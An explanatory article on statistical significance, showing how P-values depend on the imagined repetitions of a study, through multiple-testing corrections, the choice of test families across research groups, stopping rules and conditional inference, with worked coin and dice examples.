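# Why the same data can be significant for one research group and not for another

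## What a P-value is and which repetitions it refers to

A P-value is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, with smaller values meaning more surprise. The reasoning goes back at least to 1710, when John Arbuthnot noticed that London had recorded more newborn boys than girls in each of 82 successive years, and calculated that a fair coin would give such a run with probability 1 in 2^82. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) suggested 0.05, or 1 in 20, as a convenient limit for calling a result significant. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (Ting, 2026) describes how journal editors and reviewers still often judge whether a study offers anything new by whether its P-value is below 0.05, and how funders and universities then judge researchers by what the journals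 accept.

One would expect two research groups with the same data and the same test to agree on whether a result is significant. They may not. A P-value is a probability, and it refers to a long series of repetitions of the study that nobody carries out. Somebody has to decide what those repetitions look like: how much data each one contains, when it ends, how many other tests go with it. Groups that imagine different repetitions can begin with identical numbers and end with opposite verdicts. (Analysts who choose different models or variables for one dataset also disagree, but they have calculated different results to begin with, and that is another matter.)

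### One coin, twenty flips

Suppose someone suspects that a coin is biased, flips it 20 times and gets 15 heads. They test the claim that the coin is fair, meaning that heads has probability one half on every flip and no flip affects another. Statisticians call the claim being tested the null hypothesis. It is usually a claim that there is no effect, such as that a drug does nothing or that two groups have the same average.

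The tester also needs a test statistic, a single number calculated from the data that measures how far they depart from what is expected under the null hypothesis. For the coin, this can be the number of heads. A fair coin gives 10 heads on average, so 15 heads is a departure of 5.

The P-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The tester would have been just as suspicious of too many tails, so for 15 heads in 20 flips, "at least as extreme" means 15 or more heads or 5 or fewer. Twenty flips can produce 2^20 = 1,048,576 different sequences of heads and tails, all equally likely if the coin is fair. Of these, 15,504 contain exactly 15 heads, 4,845 contain 16, 1,140 contain 17, 190 contain 18, 20 contain 19, and 1 contains 20. That makes 21,700 sequences, and another 21,700 contain 5 or fewer heads. The P-value is therefore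 43,400 / 1,048,576, or about 0.041. If the coin had landed heads 14 times, the P-value would have been about 0.115.

The tester compares the P-value with alpha, a significance threshold that researchers fix in advance, often at 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the P-value is no larger than alpha. At a threshold of 0.05, 15 heads is significant but 14 is not. A fair coin will sometimes land heads 15 times in 20, however, and the tester will then reject a null hypothesis that is true. This mistake is called a false positive, or Type I error. With a fair coin, it would happen in about 4.1 per cent of repetitions. The rate is slightly under 5 per cent because the number of heads is always a whole number, so no possible result has a P-value between 0.041 and 0.115.

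The P-value is not the probability that the coin is fair. Its calculation assumes a fair coin, so it cannot also show how likely that assumption is. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, describes a simulated series of tests in which half of the null hypotheses are true. Among the tests with a P-value near 0.05, at least 22 per cent of the null hypotheses are true, and typically more than half are.

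### Results that did not occur

The coin in the example landed heads exactly 15 times, but most of the 43,400 sequences in the count have a different number of heads. Why should the count include results the tester never saw, such as 16 heads or 3?

The probability of the observed result alone would make a poor test. Ten heads in 20 flips fits a fair coin as well as any result could, yet its probability is only 0.18. In 1,000 flips, the probability of exactly 500 heads is about 0.025. A tester who rejected the null hypothesis whenever the observed result had a probability below 0.05 would therefore conclude that a coin was biased if it landed heads in exactly half of 1,000 flips.

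Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, reprinted from a book of 1935, gives the classic argument for including more extreme results in a P-value. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher proposes to give her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and ask her to sort them. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so without this ability she has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. If she gets three of each kind right and one wrong, her score matches 16 of the 70 selections. Fisher adds the one perfect selection, giving 17 in 70, or 0.24, which is far from significant. To show why the perfect score belongs in the sum, Fisher swaps the frequencies, so that guessing gives three right once in 70 trials and four right 16 times. Three right would then be rare, but it should impress nobody, because guessing would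 often do better.

The null hypothesis has to be exact enough to give each of the 70 selections a probability. "She cannot tell the difference" does this, but "She can tell the difference" does not because it leaves open how often she would be right. The experimenter must also, in Fisher's words, "forecast all possible results of the experiment" before interpreting the actual result.

What is on that list depends on the design. Fisher considers a variant in which the experimenter tosses a coin for each cup to decide what goes in first, instead of fixing four of each. There are then 2^8 = 256 possible arrangements. Suppose the tosses happen to produce four cups of each kind, and the woman sorts all eight correctly. The cups and her answers could be identical to those of a perfect score in the original experiment, but the P-value is now 1/256, or 0.004, where before it was 1/70, or 0.014. At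 an alpha of 0.01 one of these is significant and the other is not. (The task is not quite the same for her, as she no longer knows that there are four of each. The difference in the P-value, though, comes entirely from counting arrangements that did not come up.)

Such lists are usually thought of as frequencies over hypothetical repetitions of the study. Fisher wrote in 1925 of an "infinite hypothetical population" from which a sample comes. For the coin, each repetition consists of 20 flips of a fair coin, and about 41 in every 1,000 repetitions would be at least as lopsided as the 15 heads and 5 tails observed. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017) stresses that, after one experiment, researchers can claim only that a long series of such experiments would have had a certain rate of false positives if the null hypothesis had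 been true. The series is imaginary, and the observed flips do not determine what it should contain.

### Several tests at once

A repetition can contain more than one test. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) describes researchers who compare the activity of 20 genes between patients and healthy people, testing each gene at an alpha of 0.05. Even if none of the genes differs between the groups, on average one of the 20 tests will be significant.

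Two definitions help here. A test family is the set of tests for which researchers control one joint error rate. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. Suppose that a family has m tests, that every null hypothesis in it is true (a claim known as the joint null hypothesis), that the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the others, and that each has a false positive probability of exactly alpha. Then:

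1. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − alpha.
2. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all m tests avoid one with probability (1 − alpha)^m.
3. In every other case there is at least one false positive, so the familywise error rate is 1 − (1 − alpha)^m.

For two independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. This is slightly less than twice 0.05 because there is a 0.0025 probability that both tests give false positives. With 20 such tests, the probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, so a group that runs them is more likely than not to report at least one effect that does not exist.

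The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests in the family and uses the result as the threshold for each test.

| Tests in the family | Familywise error rate at 0.05 per test | Bonferroni threshold per test | Familywise error rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0975 | 0.025 | 0.0494 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.0489 |
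| 20 | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 0.0488 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.0005 | 0.0488 |

The table assumes independent tests, but the correction works without that assumption, because the probability that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, and m tests at alpha/m each add up to alpha. Independent tests allow a very slightly looser threshold, 1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/m), which for 20 tests is 0.00256 instead of 0.0025; *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* gives alpha/m as the usual approximation in practice. When tests are correlated, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary by a wider margin. If 20 tests were so closely related that they always gave the same result, they would amount to one test, with a familywise error rate of 0.05 before any correction, and Bonferroni would lower it to 0.0025 for no benefit. Real cases are milder, but *Distal outcomes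 in mixture modeling* notes that statisticians widely regard the correction as too conservative where many tests are correlated. A stricter threshold also misses more real effects.

Jafari and Ansari-Pour give an example with ten genes, four of which have P-values below 0.05: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.006 and 0.03. The Bonferroni threshold for ten tests is 0.005, so only the first two remain significant. If the researchers had measured only the gene with a P-value of 0.006, they would have reported a significant difference. Because they also measured nine other genes, they do not, even though that gene's data are the same.

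Many researchers make no correction for multiple tests. *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses* covers published analyses that pool trials of blood-thinning drugs. Each analysis contained between 2 and 67 tests. The median was 10, which gives a familywise error rate of 0.40 by the formula above. Only two of the analyses described any attempt to manage this risk. Under the formula's assumptions, 0.40 is the chance of at least one false positive among the 10 tests, not the chance that a given published conclusion is false.

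The correction is easy to calculate once someone has decided which tests belong to the family, but there is no agreed rule for deciding that. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes two common guidelines: tests form a family if researchers run them without a prior hypothesis, to see what turns up, or if together they bear on the same research question. Statisticians can still disagree about how to apply these guidelines. In an experiment that varies both a drug and a diet, some would put the test of the drug's effect and the test of whether that effect depends on the diet into separate families, because they answer different questions, while others would put them into one. Researchers are usually advised to define the family in advance and justify it. This is harder when separate researchers each run one test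 on a shared dataset, as in an example that Thompson and colleagues construct.

### Two uses of a P-value

Researchers put P-values to two different uses, and the word "significant" belongs to both.

In Fisher's significance test, a smaller P-value means stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, and no threshold is necessary. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are therefore about equally strong evidence, according to Perezgonzalez (2015), *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*. Fisher used "significant" to mean something like "worth following up", according to Lew (2019), *A reckless guide to P-values*. He held that no single experiment, however significant, could establish a phenomenon. To establish one, a researcher would have to know how to run an experiment that rarely fails to give a significant result.

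Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the hypothesis test as a decision rule with a known error rate. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they gave up on judging whether any particular hypothesis is true and looked for rules of behaviour which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". Before the experiment, the researcher chooses alpha and a sample size large enough to limit the risk of accepting a false null hypothesis. Afterwards, the researcher either rejects the null hypothesis or does not. A P-value is a convenient way to make that decision, but it matters only whether the value falls above or below alpha.

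In Berger's example, two experiments give P-values of 0.021 and 0.0037. Fisher would report both values and treat the second as much stronger evidence. Neyman, having set alpha at 0.05, would report an error rate of 0.05 for both. Most researchers today learn a mixture of the two procedures, in which they quote the exact P-value as evidence and also mechanically reject the null hypothesis when P is below 0.05. Lew traces the mixture partly to textbook authors who did not want to take sides in the long and bitter feud between Fisher and Neyman.

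## How two groups can reach different verdicts on one dataset

Thompson and colleagues imagine a dataset with three variables, v1, v2 and v3. One researcher tests whether v1 is related to v2 and whether v1 is related to v3. The null hypothesis in each test is that there is no relation. The P-values are 0.001 for v2 and 0.04 for v3. Because the researcher ran two tests, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. Only the relation with v2 is significant, so the researcher publishes both tests and reports one positive finding.

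In another version of the story, the researcher tests only v2. A single test needs no correction, and the P-value of 0.001 is well below 0.05, so the researcher publishes the finding and puts the dataset online. A second researcher downloads it and tests v1 against v3. The P-value is 0.04, as before. The second researcher has also run just one test, and 0.04 is below 0.05, so they publish a second positive finding.

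The two versions have the same measurements, tests and P-values, and differ only in who did the work and when. Thompson and colleagues find the resulting difference in verdicts "troubling" unless someone can give a good reason for it.

Both thresholds are calculated correctly. The lone researcher imagines repeatedly drawing new samples and running two tests on each. For two independent tests of true null hypotheses, the familywise error rate is 0.0975 at a threshold of 0.05 and just under 0.05 at a threshold of 0.025. In the other version, the second researcher imagines testing only v3 on each new sample, so the false positive rate is 0.05 without any correction.

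The lone researcher could keep the finding about v3 by using a different correction. *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA* (Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues, 2014) describes a stepwise form of Bonferroni, often called Holm's method. With two tests, the researcher first compares the smaller P-value with 0.025. If it is significant, the researcher compares the larger one with 0.05; otherwise, neither is significant. This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 0.05 and misses fewer real effects than ordinary Bonferroni. Here 0.001 is below 0.025 and 0.04 is below 0.05, so the lone researcher reports two findings, as the two separate researchers do.

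The disagreement returns if the P-value for v2 is 0.03 instead of 0.001. The lone researcher then reports no findings, while two separate researchers still report two. The stepwise method also makes the verdict on v3 depend on the result for v2. Cramer and colleagues admit this may seem odd when the two are unrelated.

Published research contains larger versions of the example. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) collected papers that use NHANES, a US health survey that aims to recruit around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. Each paper linked a single predictor, such as a nutrient, to a health condition. Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers. All 28 reported a significant association, and none corrected for the tests in the other 27.

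Suchak and colleagues then treated the 28 results as one family of tests. They controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and only 13 of the 28 stayed significant. A Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of 0.05/28 or about 0.0018, would leave 12. Vitamin D, with a P-value of 0.032, was no longer significant. Of the two papers on physical activity, only one had a result that stayed significant. A single group that tested all 28 predictors could therefore have published very different conclusions from 28 groups that tested one each.

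This does not show that the 15 findings that lost significance are false. The papers drew on different years of the survey, so their data only partly overlap. 28 is just the number of papers the search found, while the latest cycle of NHANES has over 700 variables. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how many hypotheses the correction should cover.

### Choosing the family

With v1, v2 and v3, the only choice was between a family of one test and a family of two, but real experiments offer more options. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, describes an experiment with six groups, combining two genotypes (one normal and one with a gene disabled) with three doses of a compound (none, low and high). The standard analysis, a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), gives three P-values, one each for genotype, dose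 and their interaction (whether the effect of the dose depends on the genotype).

Researchers rarely correct these three P-values for one another, even though they come from the same data and the same statistical model. Cramer and colleagues reviewed 819 papers that six leading psychology journals published in 2010. Almost half used an ANOVA with two or more factors, and only about 1 per cent of those made any correction. With three independent tests, the familywise error rate is 14 per cent. Adding a third factor produces seven tests and an error rate of 30 per cent, and adding a fourth produces 15 tests and an error rate of 54 per cent.

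Yet the same researchers often do correct when they compare individual doses, such as no dose with a low dose and no dose with a high dose in the normal animals. Lazic points out that the custom changes again if the experiment measures the activity of about 20,000 genes instead of one outcome. The groups and doses are the same, but the family is now usually a single comparison, such as no dose with a low dose in the normal animals, across all 20,000 genes. The correction doesn't account for the other dose or the other genotype. Lazic asks why researchers don't multiply the number of genes by the number of comparisons between groups if they want to limit false positives in the whole experiment.

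| Family in the genotype and dose experiment | Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 0.05 |
| Low and high dose, each against none, in normal animals | 2 | 0.025 |
| Genotype, dose and interaction | 3 | 0.0167 |
| One comparison across all genes | 20,000 | 0.0000025 |
| All 15 pairs of groups across all genes | 300,000 | 0.00000017 |

Suppose one gene responds to the low dose in normal animals with a P-value of 0.001. If a group measured only this gene, the result would still be clearly significant after correcting for both dose comparisons, but for a group that measured every gene, the same P-value is 400 times too large to be significant.

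A family not listed in the table might contain every test that bears on one research question, but that question can be broad or narrow. Researchers who damage a region of the brain in mice could ask whether this affects behaviour, which would bring in tests of memory, mood and movement, or only whether it affects movement. Lazic also considers all the tests in one figure, all the tests in a paper, those in its supplement, those the researchers never published and those they published elsewhere. He does not recommend any of these. He objects that many families are sensible, and that researchers mostly follow the habits of their field and the default settings of their software. They also have a reason to prefer small families, which have looser thresholds.

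Cramer and colleagues apply the guideline that tests without a prior hypothesis form a family. The software prints three P-values for any two-factor ANOVA, but they form a family of three tests for a researcher who is exploring, while a researcher who predicted a particular effect has a family of one. In their invented example, the interaction has a P-value of 0.0195. A researcher who predicted the interaction can report it as a finding because the P-value is below 0.05, but one who was exploring cannot, because the threshold for a family of three is 0.0167.

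### Four histories of contact

Besides the number of tests, what the groups know of each other can vary. Suppose group A tests v2 and gets a P-value of 0.001, and group B tests v3 and gets 0.04. The data and both P-values are the same whether or not the groups know of each other. The table shows a natural way to interpret the results under four possible histories. The error rates assume that every null hypothesis is true and that the tests are independent.

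| Contact between the groups | What happens in each imagined repetition | Family | Threshold | Verdict on P = 0.04 | Chance that A or B has a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never meet | A new sample, on which each group runs its own test | One test each | 0.05 | Significant | 0.0975 |
| They compare notes after publishing | The same, followed by a conversation | One test each at first; two if they then pool their tests | 0.05, then 0.025 | Significant, then not | 0.0975, then 0.049 |
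| They divided the tests beforehand | A new sample, on which one joint project runs both tests | Two tests | 0.025 | Not significant | 0.049 |
| B chose its test after seeing A's result | A new sample, A's test, and then whatever B picks in response | At least two tests | 0.025 or lower | Not significant | 0.0975 uncorrected and 0.049 at 0.025, if B always runs exactly one test |

Groups that never meet cannot correct for each other's tests. B uses a threshold of 0.05 only to limit its own false positive rate to 5 per cent. Someone who later reads both papers can count two tests and apply a threshold of 0.025 to B's result. That reader and B would then disagree about whether v3 is significant, even though they agree about everything that happened.

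When the groups compare notes after publishing, they have already made every decision, so the conversation does not change the number of tests in any repetition of the study. Should B withdraw its claim about v3 only because it has learned that A exists?

Philosophers have debated a similar question, whether a reader who learns of other studies should lose confidence in the first one. *Multiple studies and weak evidential defeat* (Effingham and Price, 2017) discusses Matthew Kotzen's argument that the reader should not, whatever the other studies' results. Kotzen's example is a vat of a million dice, of which one per cent always land on six and the rest are fair. If someone draws a die, rolls it three times and gets three sixes, the probability that it is biased is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/216), or about 0.69. Rolling 99,999 other dice from the vat does not change that probability.

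Effingham and Price agree that the mere existence of other studies makes no difference, but they think the results of those studies can. Kotzen assumes we know that 1 per cent of the dice are biased. But nobody knows what share of the hypotheses scientists test are true, and other studies' results are evidence about that share. If half of 100,000 dice landed on six three times in a row, about half are probably biased, and the probability that a die with three sixes is biased rises to 0.995. If only about 460 did, as we would expect if all the dice were fair, that probability falls close to zero.

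By this reasoning, A's strong result for v2 could make B slightly more confident about v3, since it suggests that v1 has real relationships with other variables. A Bonferroni correction instead requires stronger evidence from B, by the same amount whatever A found. The two do not directly conflict, because Effingham and Price address how confident a reader should be, while the correction limits how often a procedure produces false positives. Their argument also concerns independent studies, whereas A and B share a sample. If v2 and v3 are related, one chance pattern in that sample could produce both results.

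Whether A and B agree to divide the tests or never meet, A tests v2 and B tests v3, and any given sample produces the same two P-values. An agreement makes them look like one project with two workers, so treating their tests as a family of two seems natural. But it is hard to see why an error rate of 0.0975 should be acceptable in one case and not in the other.

Thompson and colleagues argue that neither a delay nor a change of analyst can create a new family of tests. Otherwise, researchers could correct for multiple tests just by waiting before running the next one, or by "crowd-sourcing the analysis". They suggest a rule of thumb that tests that would form a family if one person ran them all at once still form one when different people run them at different times. They also propose corrections that depend on the order of testing. Under their rule of thumb, the groups that never met, the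 groups that met afterwards and the groups that planned together all have the same family, though the rule does not determine whether v2 and v3 belong together.

*Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials* (Howard, Brown and colleagues, 2018) considers a parallel case in clinical trials, where two drugs each have their own control group. If two teams test the drugs in separate trials, nobody expects a correction for multiple testing. Putting both comparisons into one trial protocol does not change the probability of an error, so Howard and colleagues see no reason to correct just because the protocol is shared. They treat tests as a family if the tests contribute to a single claim, such as that a drug works at one dose or another. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, likewise holds that separate claims about separate hypotheses need no correction.

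B's position is different if it chose v3 after seeing A's result, because B might have tested a fourth variable or left the dataset alone if A had found no relation between v1 and v2. *Data Gluttony* (Dale, Rodu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common cycle in research on large public datasets, in which one researcher publishes a result and another reads it, thinks of a related hypothesis and tests it on the same data. The paper treats this as an indirect way of peeking at the data before choosing a hypothesis. Lazic argues that when researchers take a hypothesis from a pattern in the data, the correction would have to include every test they might have run if they had noticed a different pattern, and nobody can count those tests.

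How much this matters depends on how B would have responded to other results. Assume again that every null hypothesis is true, that the tests are independent and that both groups use 0.05:

- If B would have tested v3 whatever A found, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.0975, as it is for groups that never meet.
- If B would have tested v3 after a significant result and v4 after any other, B still runs exactly one test in every repetition, and the chance is still 0.0975.
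- If B would have tested v3 after a significant result and otherwise nothing, the chance is 0.05, because B can have a false positive only when A already has one.
- If B would have tried ten variables and reported the one with the smallest P-value, there are 11 tests in all, and the chance is 1 − 0.95^11, or about 0.43.

The 0.05 in the third case means that B can sometimes follow A without any correction. Some clinical trials use this on purpose. The researchers compare the high dose with the control first and test the low dose only if the high dose gives a significant result, which lets them test both at 0.05. Lazic criticises this as a way to avoid any real correction, but it keeps the familywise error rate at 0.05. If B had committed in advance to this order and to v3, its P-value of 0.04 would be significant. If B picked v3 from many possibilities because A's paper made it look promising,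 there is no definite threshold for judging the 0.04.

Contact between the groups alters the procedure if there is any sample on which they would have run different tests without it. A conversation after publication does not alter the procedure. Neither does an agreement to divide the tests, provided that each group would have chosen the same test on its own. If both would have tested v2, the agreement did alter the procedure. When the procedure is unaltered, contact changes only the description of the work, and any change in the verdict comes from a decision about which tests to count together. When B follows A's lead, there are samples on which B would otherwise have done something else, and the error rates can change as well.

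### When one false positive makes another likely

Groups that share data often run tests that are not independent. Suppose groups A and B each test a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, and let c be the probability that B gets a false positive if A does. The chance that both get one is then 0.05 × c, so the chance that at least one does is 0.10 − 0.05 × c.

If the two test statistics are independent, c, the probability that one group has a false positive given that the other does, is 0.05, and the familywise error rate is 0.0975. If the test statistics are identical, c is 1, and both groups have a false positive in the same 5 per cent of repetitions. The average number of false positives is 0.10 per repetition in either case. As the tests become more alike, the familywise error rate falls, but a false positive in one group is more likely to be accompanied by one in the other.

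Dale and colleagues simulated seven treatments that have no effect. In one design, they compared all seven with the same control group of 100 patients. In the other, each treatment had its own control group. They ran each design 10,000 times with a significance threshold of 0.05 per test. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Shared control group | Separate control groups |
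|---|---|---|
| False positive rate per test | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| At least one false positive among the seven | 0.232 | 0.310 |
| Three or more false positives | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Chance that a second treatment has a false positive if a first one does | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one of the other six does | 0.56 | 0.26 |

The shared control group causes the difference. If its patients do unusually badly, all seven treatments look good at once. When two treatments share an entire control group, and all three groups are the same size, the correlation between the two test statistics is 0.5. With less overlap, the correlation falls proportionally. The shared design has a lower familywise error rate, but if a later study overturns one of its findings, it is more likely than not that another is wrong too.

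Howard and colleagues found the same pattern for two treatments and concluded that sharing a control group does not by itself justify a familywise correction. They add that the standard corrections do not control the chance of several false positives occurring together. A Bonferroni correction makes a first error less likely but may do little to prevent a second once the first has happened.

The dependence can be much stronger when B's hypothesis is based on A's finding. In another simulation, Dale and colleagues gave two groups of 100 patients the same survival prospects and tested for a difference after one year and again after five. The one-year test gave a false positive in 508 of 10,000 runs, and in 431 of those (85 per cent) the five-year test gave one too.

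Suppose A publishes the one-year result, and B reads it and then runs the five-year test on the same patients. Over all 10,000 runs, the five-year test has a false positive rate of 5.2 per cent, about the rate set by its threshold. But if B tests only because A found a difference, the relevant runs may be the 508 in which A found one, and in those the rate is 85 per cent. B has calculated its P-value correctly, and the result seems to support A's finding, but B would probably have got the same result even if that finding were false.

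One remedy is to split the patients at random, run the one-year test on one half and, if it is significant, run the five-year test on the other half. The errors are then independent, but each test has a smaller sample. Dale and colleagues give an example with 100 control patients and two effective treatments, each given to 50 patients. Each comparison misses the effect 18 per cent of the time if both use all the controls, and 30 per cent of the time if they divide the controls between them. In datasets with many thousands of patients, the increase in missed effects can be negligible.

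Some groups repeat almost exactly what others have done. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that examined the same exposure and outcome as at least one other paper. Three exposure-outcome pairs had six papers each. Where such papers also use the same survey years and similar models, c is close to 1. Correcting for six separate tests would then be far too strict, but counting the papers as six confirmations would be a worse mistake.

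### Narrow and wide families

If each analyst's tests count as a separate family, a laboratory with 20 tests to run can avoid correcting for multiple tests by giving one to each of 20 colleagues, who each compare a single P-value with 0.05. If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the familywise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive) across all 20 tests is still 0.64, the same as if one group ran them all without correction.

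Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known brain scan of a dead salmon, which appeared to show brain activity because the analysis deliberately left out the usual corrections. They imagine that the first researchers had examined only one part of the salmon, found nothing and put the scan online. Others could then download it and test one region each. Sooner or later one of them would report activity in the dead fish, and that person's analysis would look sound by current standards.

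If a new analyst does not make a new family of tests, it is hard to say where the family ends. Lazic counts nearly 15,000 publications that use NHANES data. Even if each contained only one test, a Bonferroni correction for all of them would set the threshold at about 0.0000033, and a P-value of 0.001 would be about 300 times too large. The threshold would fall with every new paper, and it should be lower still because researchers do not publish all the tests they run. One of Thompson and colleagues' reviewers found it odd to correct for a family whose size nobody knows at the outset.

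It is also unclear whether the family of tests should be limited to one dataset. Two separate trials of ineffective drugs have the same 0.0975 chance of at least one false positive, but nobody asks either team to correct for the other's test.

Limiting the family to one research question avoids both extremes, but researchers again have to decide how broad a question should be. "What is v1 related to?" puts A and B in the same family, along with everyone else who tests v1, while "Is v1 related to v3?" puts B's single test in its own family, with a threshold of 0.05. Thompson and colleagues consider whether a field could keep families small by agreeing to test only narrow hypotheses. They doubt that this would work everywhere, because researchers in genetics and brain imaging often have good reason to think that some gene or brain region is involved without knowing which.

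## When the P-value depends on what the researcher would have done

Disputes over test families are about which tests to count together. But even when a researcher works alone and runs a single test, the P-value can depend on what the researcher would have done in other circumstances, which isn't in the data.

### Twelve tosses or three tails

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The researcher suspects that it favours heads, so the test is one-sided, meaning only results with too many heads count as extreme.

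If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, every imagined repetition has 12 tosses. The results at least as extreme as the observed one are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads, which together account for 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the P-value is 299/4,096 = 0.073.

If the researcher planned to keep tossing until the third tail, the number of tosses varies between repetitions. A coin that favours heads takes longer to produce three tails, so the extreme results are those in which the third tail comes on toss 12 or later. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain no more than two tails. That is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the P-value is 0.033.

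| Plan: 12 tosses | Probability | Plan: stop at the third tail | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 heads, 3 tails (observed) | 0.0537 | 9 heads, 3 tails (observed) | 0.0134 |
| 10 heads, 2 tails | 0.0161 | 10 heads, 3 tails | 0.0081 |
| 11 heads, 1 tail | 0.0029 | 11 heads, 3 tails | 0.0048 |
| 12 heads, 0 tails | 0.0002 | 12 heads, 3 tails | 0.0028 |
| | | 13 or more heads, 3 tails | 0.0037 |
| **P-value** | **0.073** | **P-value** | **0.033** |

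Below the first row, the two lists have no result in common. The probability in the first row also differs between the plans, although the exact sequence of tosses has a probability of 1/4,096 under either one. With 12 tosses fixed, the three tails can fall anywhere, which gives 220 possible sequences. Under the other plan, the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves only 55 of those sequences.

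The example comes from *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* by Lindley and Phillips (1976), according to *The likelihood principle*, a section of an online book that reuses it. At an alpha of 0.05, the researcher has a significant result under one plan and not under the other. (Someone who compares only how probable different hypotheses make the observed tosses will reach the same conclusion under both plans.)

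Suppose two researchers watch the same 12 tosses, one planning to stop after 12 and the other at the third tail. The last toss is the third tail, so both stop with the same data but different P-values. If it had been a head, only the second researcher would have continued. If a third person watched without a plan for when to stop, it is unclear what their P-value would be.

It is tempting to conclude that the researcher's intentions should simply be ignored, but stopping rules do affect how often researchers make mistakes. Suppose a researcher runs a two-sided test halfway through a large study, stops if the P-value is below 0.05, and otherwise collects the rest of the data and tests again at 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, this researcher gets a false positive about 8.3 per cent of the time. A colleague who always planned to stop at the halfway point gets one 5 per cent of the time.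 When the halfway result is significant, the two have exactly the same data. A P-value that takes no account of the second test would be right for the colleague and too small for the researcher. (E-values can avoid this difficulty because some of them keep their guarantee under any stopping rule.)

### A limit that no reading reached

In the coin example, the researcher at least chose the stopping rule. The statistician John Pratt told a story in which the P-value depends on a voltmeter that nobody used. The story appeared in the printed discussion of Allan Birnbaum's paper *On the Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Barnard and colleagues, 1962).

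Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, retell it with 25 measurements, all between 72 and 99. A statistician analyses them in the standard way and then, curious about the 99, asks how high the instrument can read. The experimenter replies that it stops at 100, but that he would have switched to a second instrument for higher values. The statistician is satisfied. The next day the experimenter mentions that the second instrument was broken and that he would not have waited for a repair. The statistician now wants a different analysis. The experimenter is outraged, because every reading was below 100 and would have been the same with a working second instrument.

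The statistician's reason is that in repetitions where some true values are above 100, the experimenter would now record them as 100, which changes the distribution of the average of 25 readings. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated to contain the true average in 95 per cent of repetitions, and with the broken instrument it might do so less often.

Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die five times to test whether it favours high numbers, and gets 8, 8, 8, 7 and 7, a total of 38. A fair die gives a total of 38 or more in 6,083 of 100,000 equally likely outcomes, so the P-value is 0.061. Now suppose the rolls are read from an electronic display that cannot show a 10 and shows a 9 instead. Rolls of 10, 10, 10, 4 and 4, which also total 38, would be displayed with a total of 35 and would no longer count as extreme. Only 4,043 outcomes now give a displayed total of 38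 or more, so the P-value falls to 0.040, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, even though the fault affected none of the five rolls.

Berger and Wolpert side with the experimenter. They argue that an instrument's limit should matter only if it leaves doubt about the true readings, and here it leaves none. The statistician can answer that someone who uses the broken display for years, and calculates P-values as though it worked, will be using the wrong error rates. Both are right, but Berger and Wolpert are judging this set of readings, while the statistician is judging a method used repeatedly.

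### Two instruments and a coin toss

Even when it is clear what the repetitions contain, they can still seem to be the wrong ones. *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) gives an example.

A researcher tosses a fair coin to choose between two instruments, takes one measurement, and knows which instrument produced it. Both are right on average, but one makes far larger errors. The null hypothesis is that the true value is zero, and the researcher wants to detect a positive value about as large as the less precise instrument's typical error. The researcher can set the threshold for significance in two ways. The conditional test is based only on repetitions with the instrument actually used. The unconditional test also includes repetitions in which the coin lands the other way, with thresholds chosen to detect as many real effects as possible while keeping the overall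 false positive rate at 0.05.

In the table, s is the standard deviation of the errors of the instrument in use. The last row assumes that the true value equals the poor instrument's s.

| | Conditional test | Unconditional test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject with the poor instrument if the reading is above | 1.64 s | 1.28 s |
| Reject with the precise instrument if the reading is above | 1.64 s | 5 s |
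| False positive rate with the poor instrument | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate with the precise instrument | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
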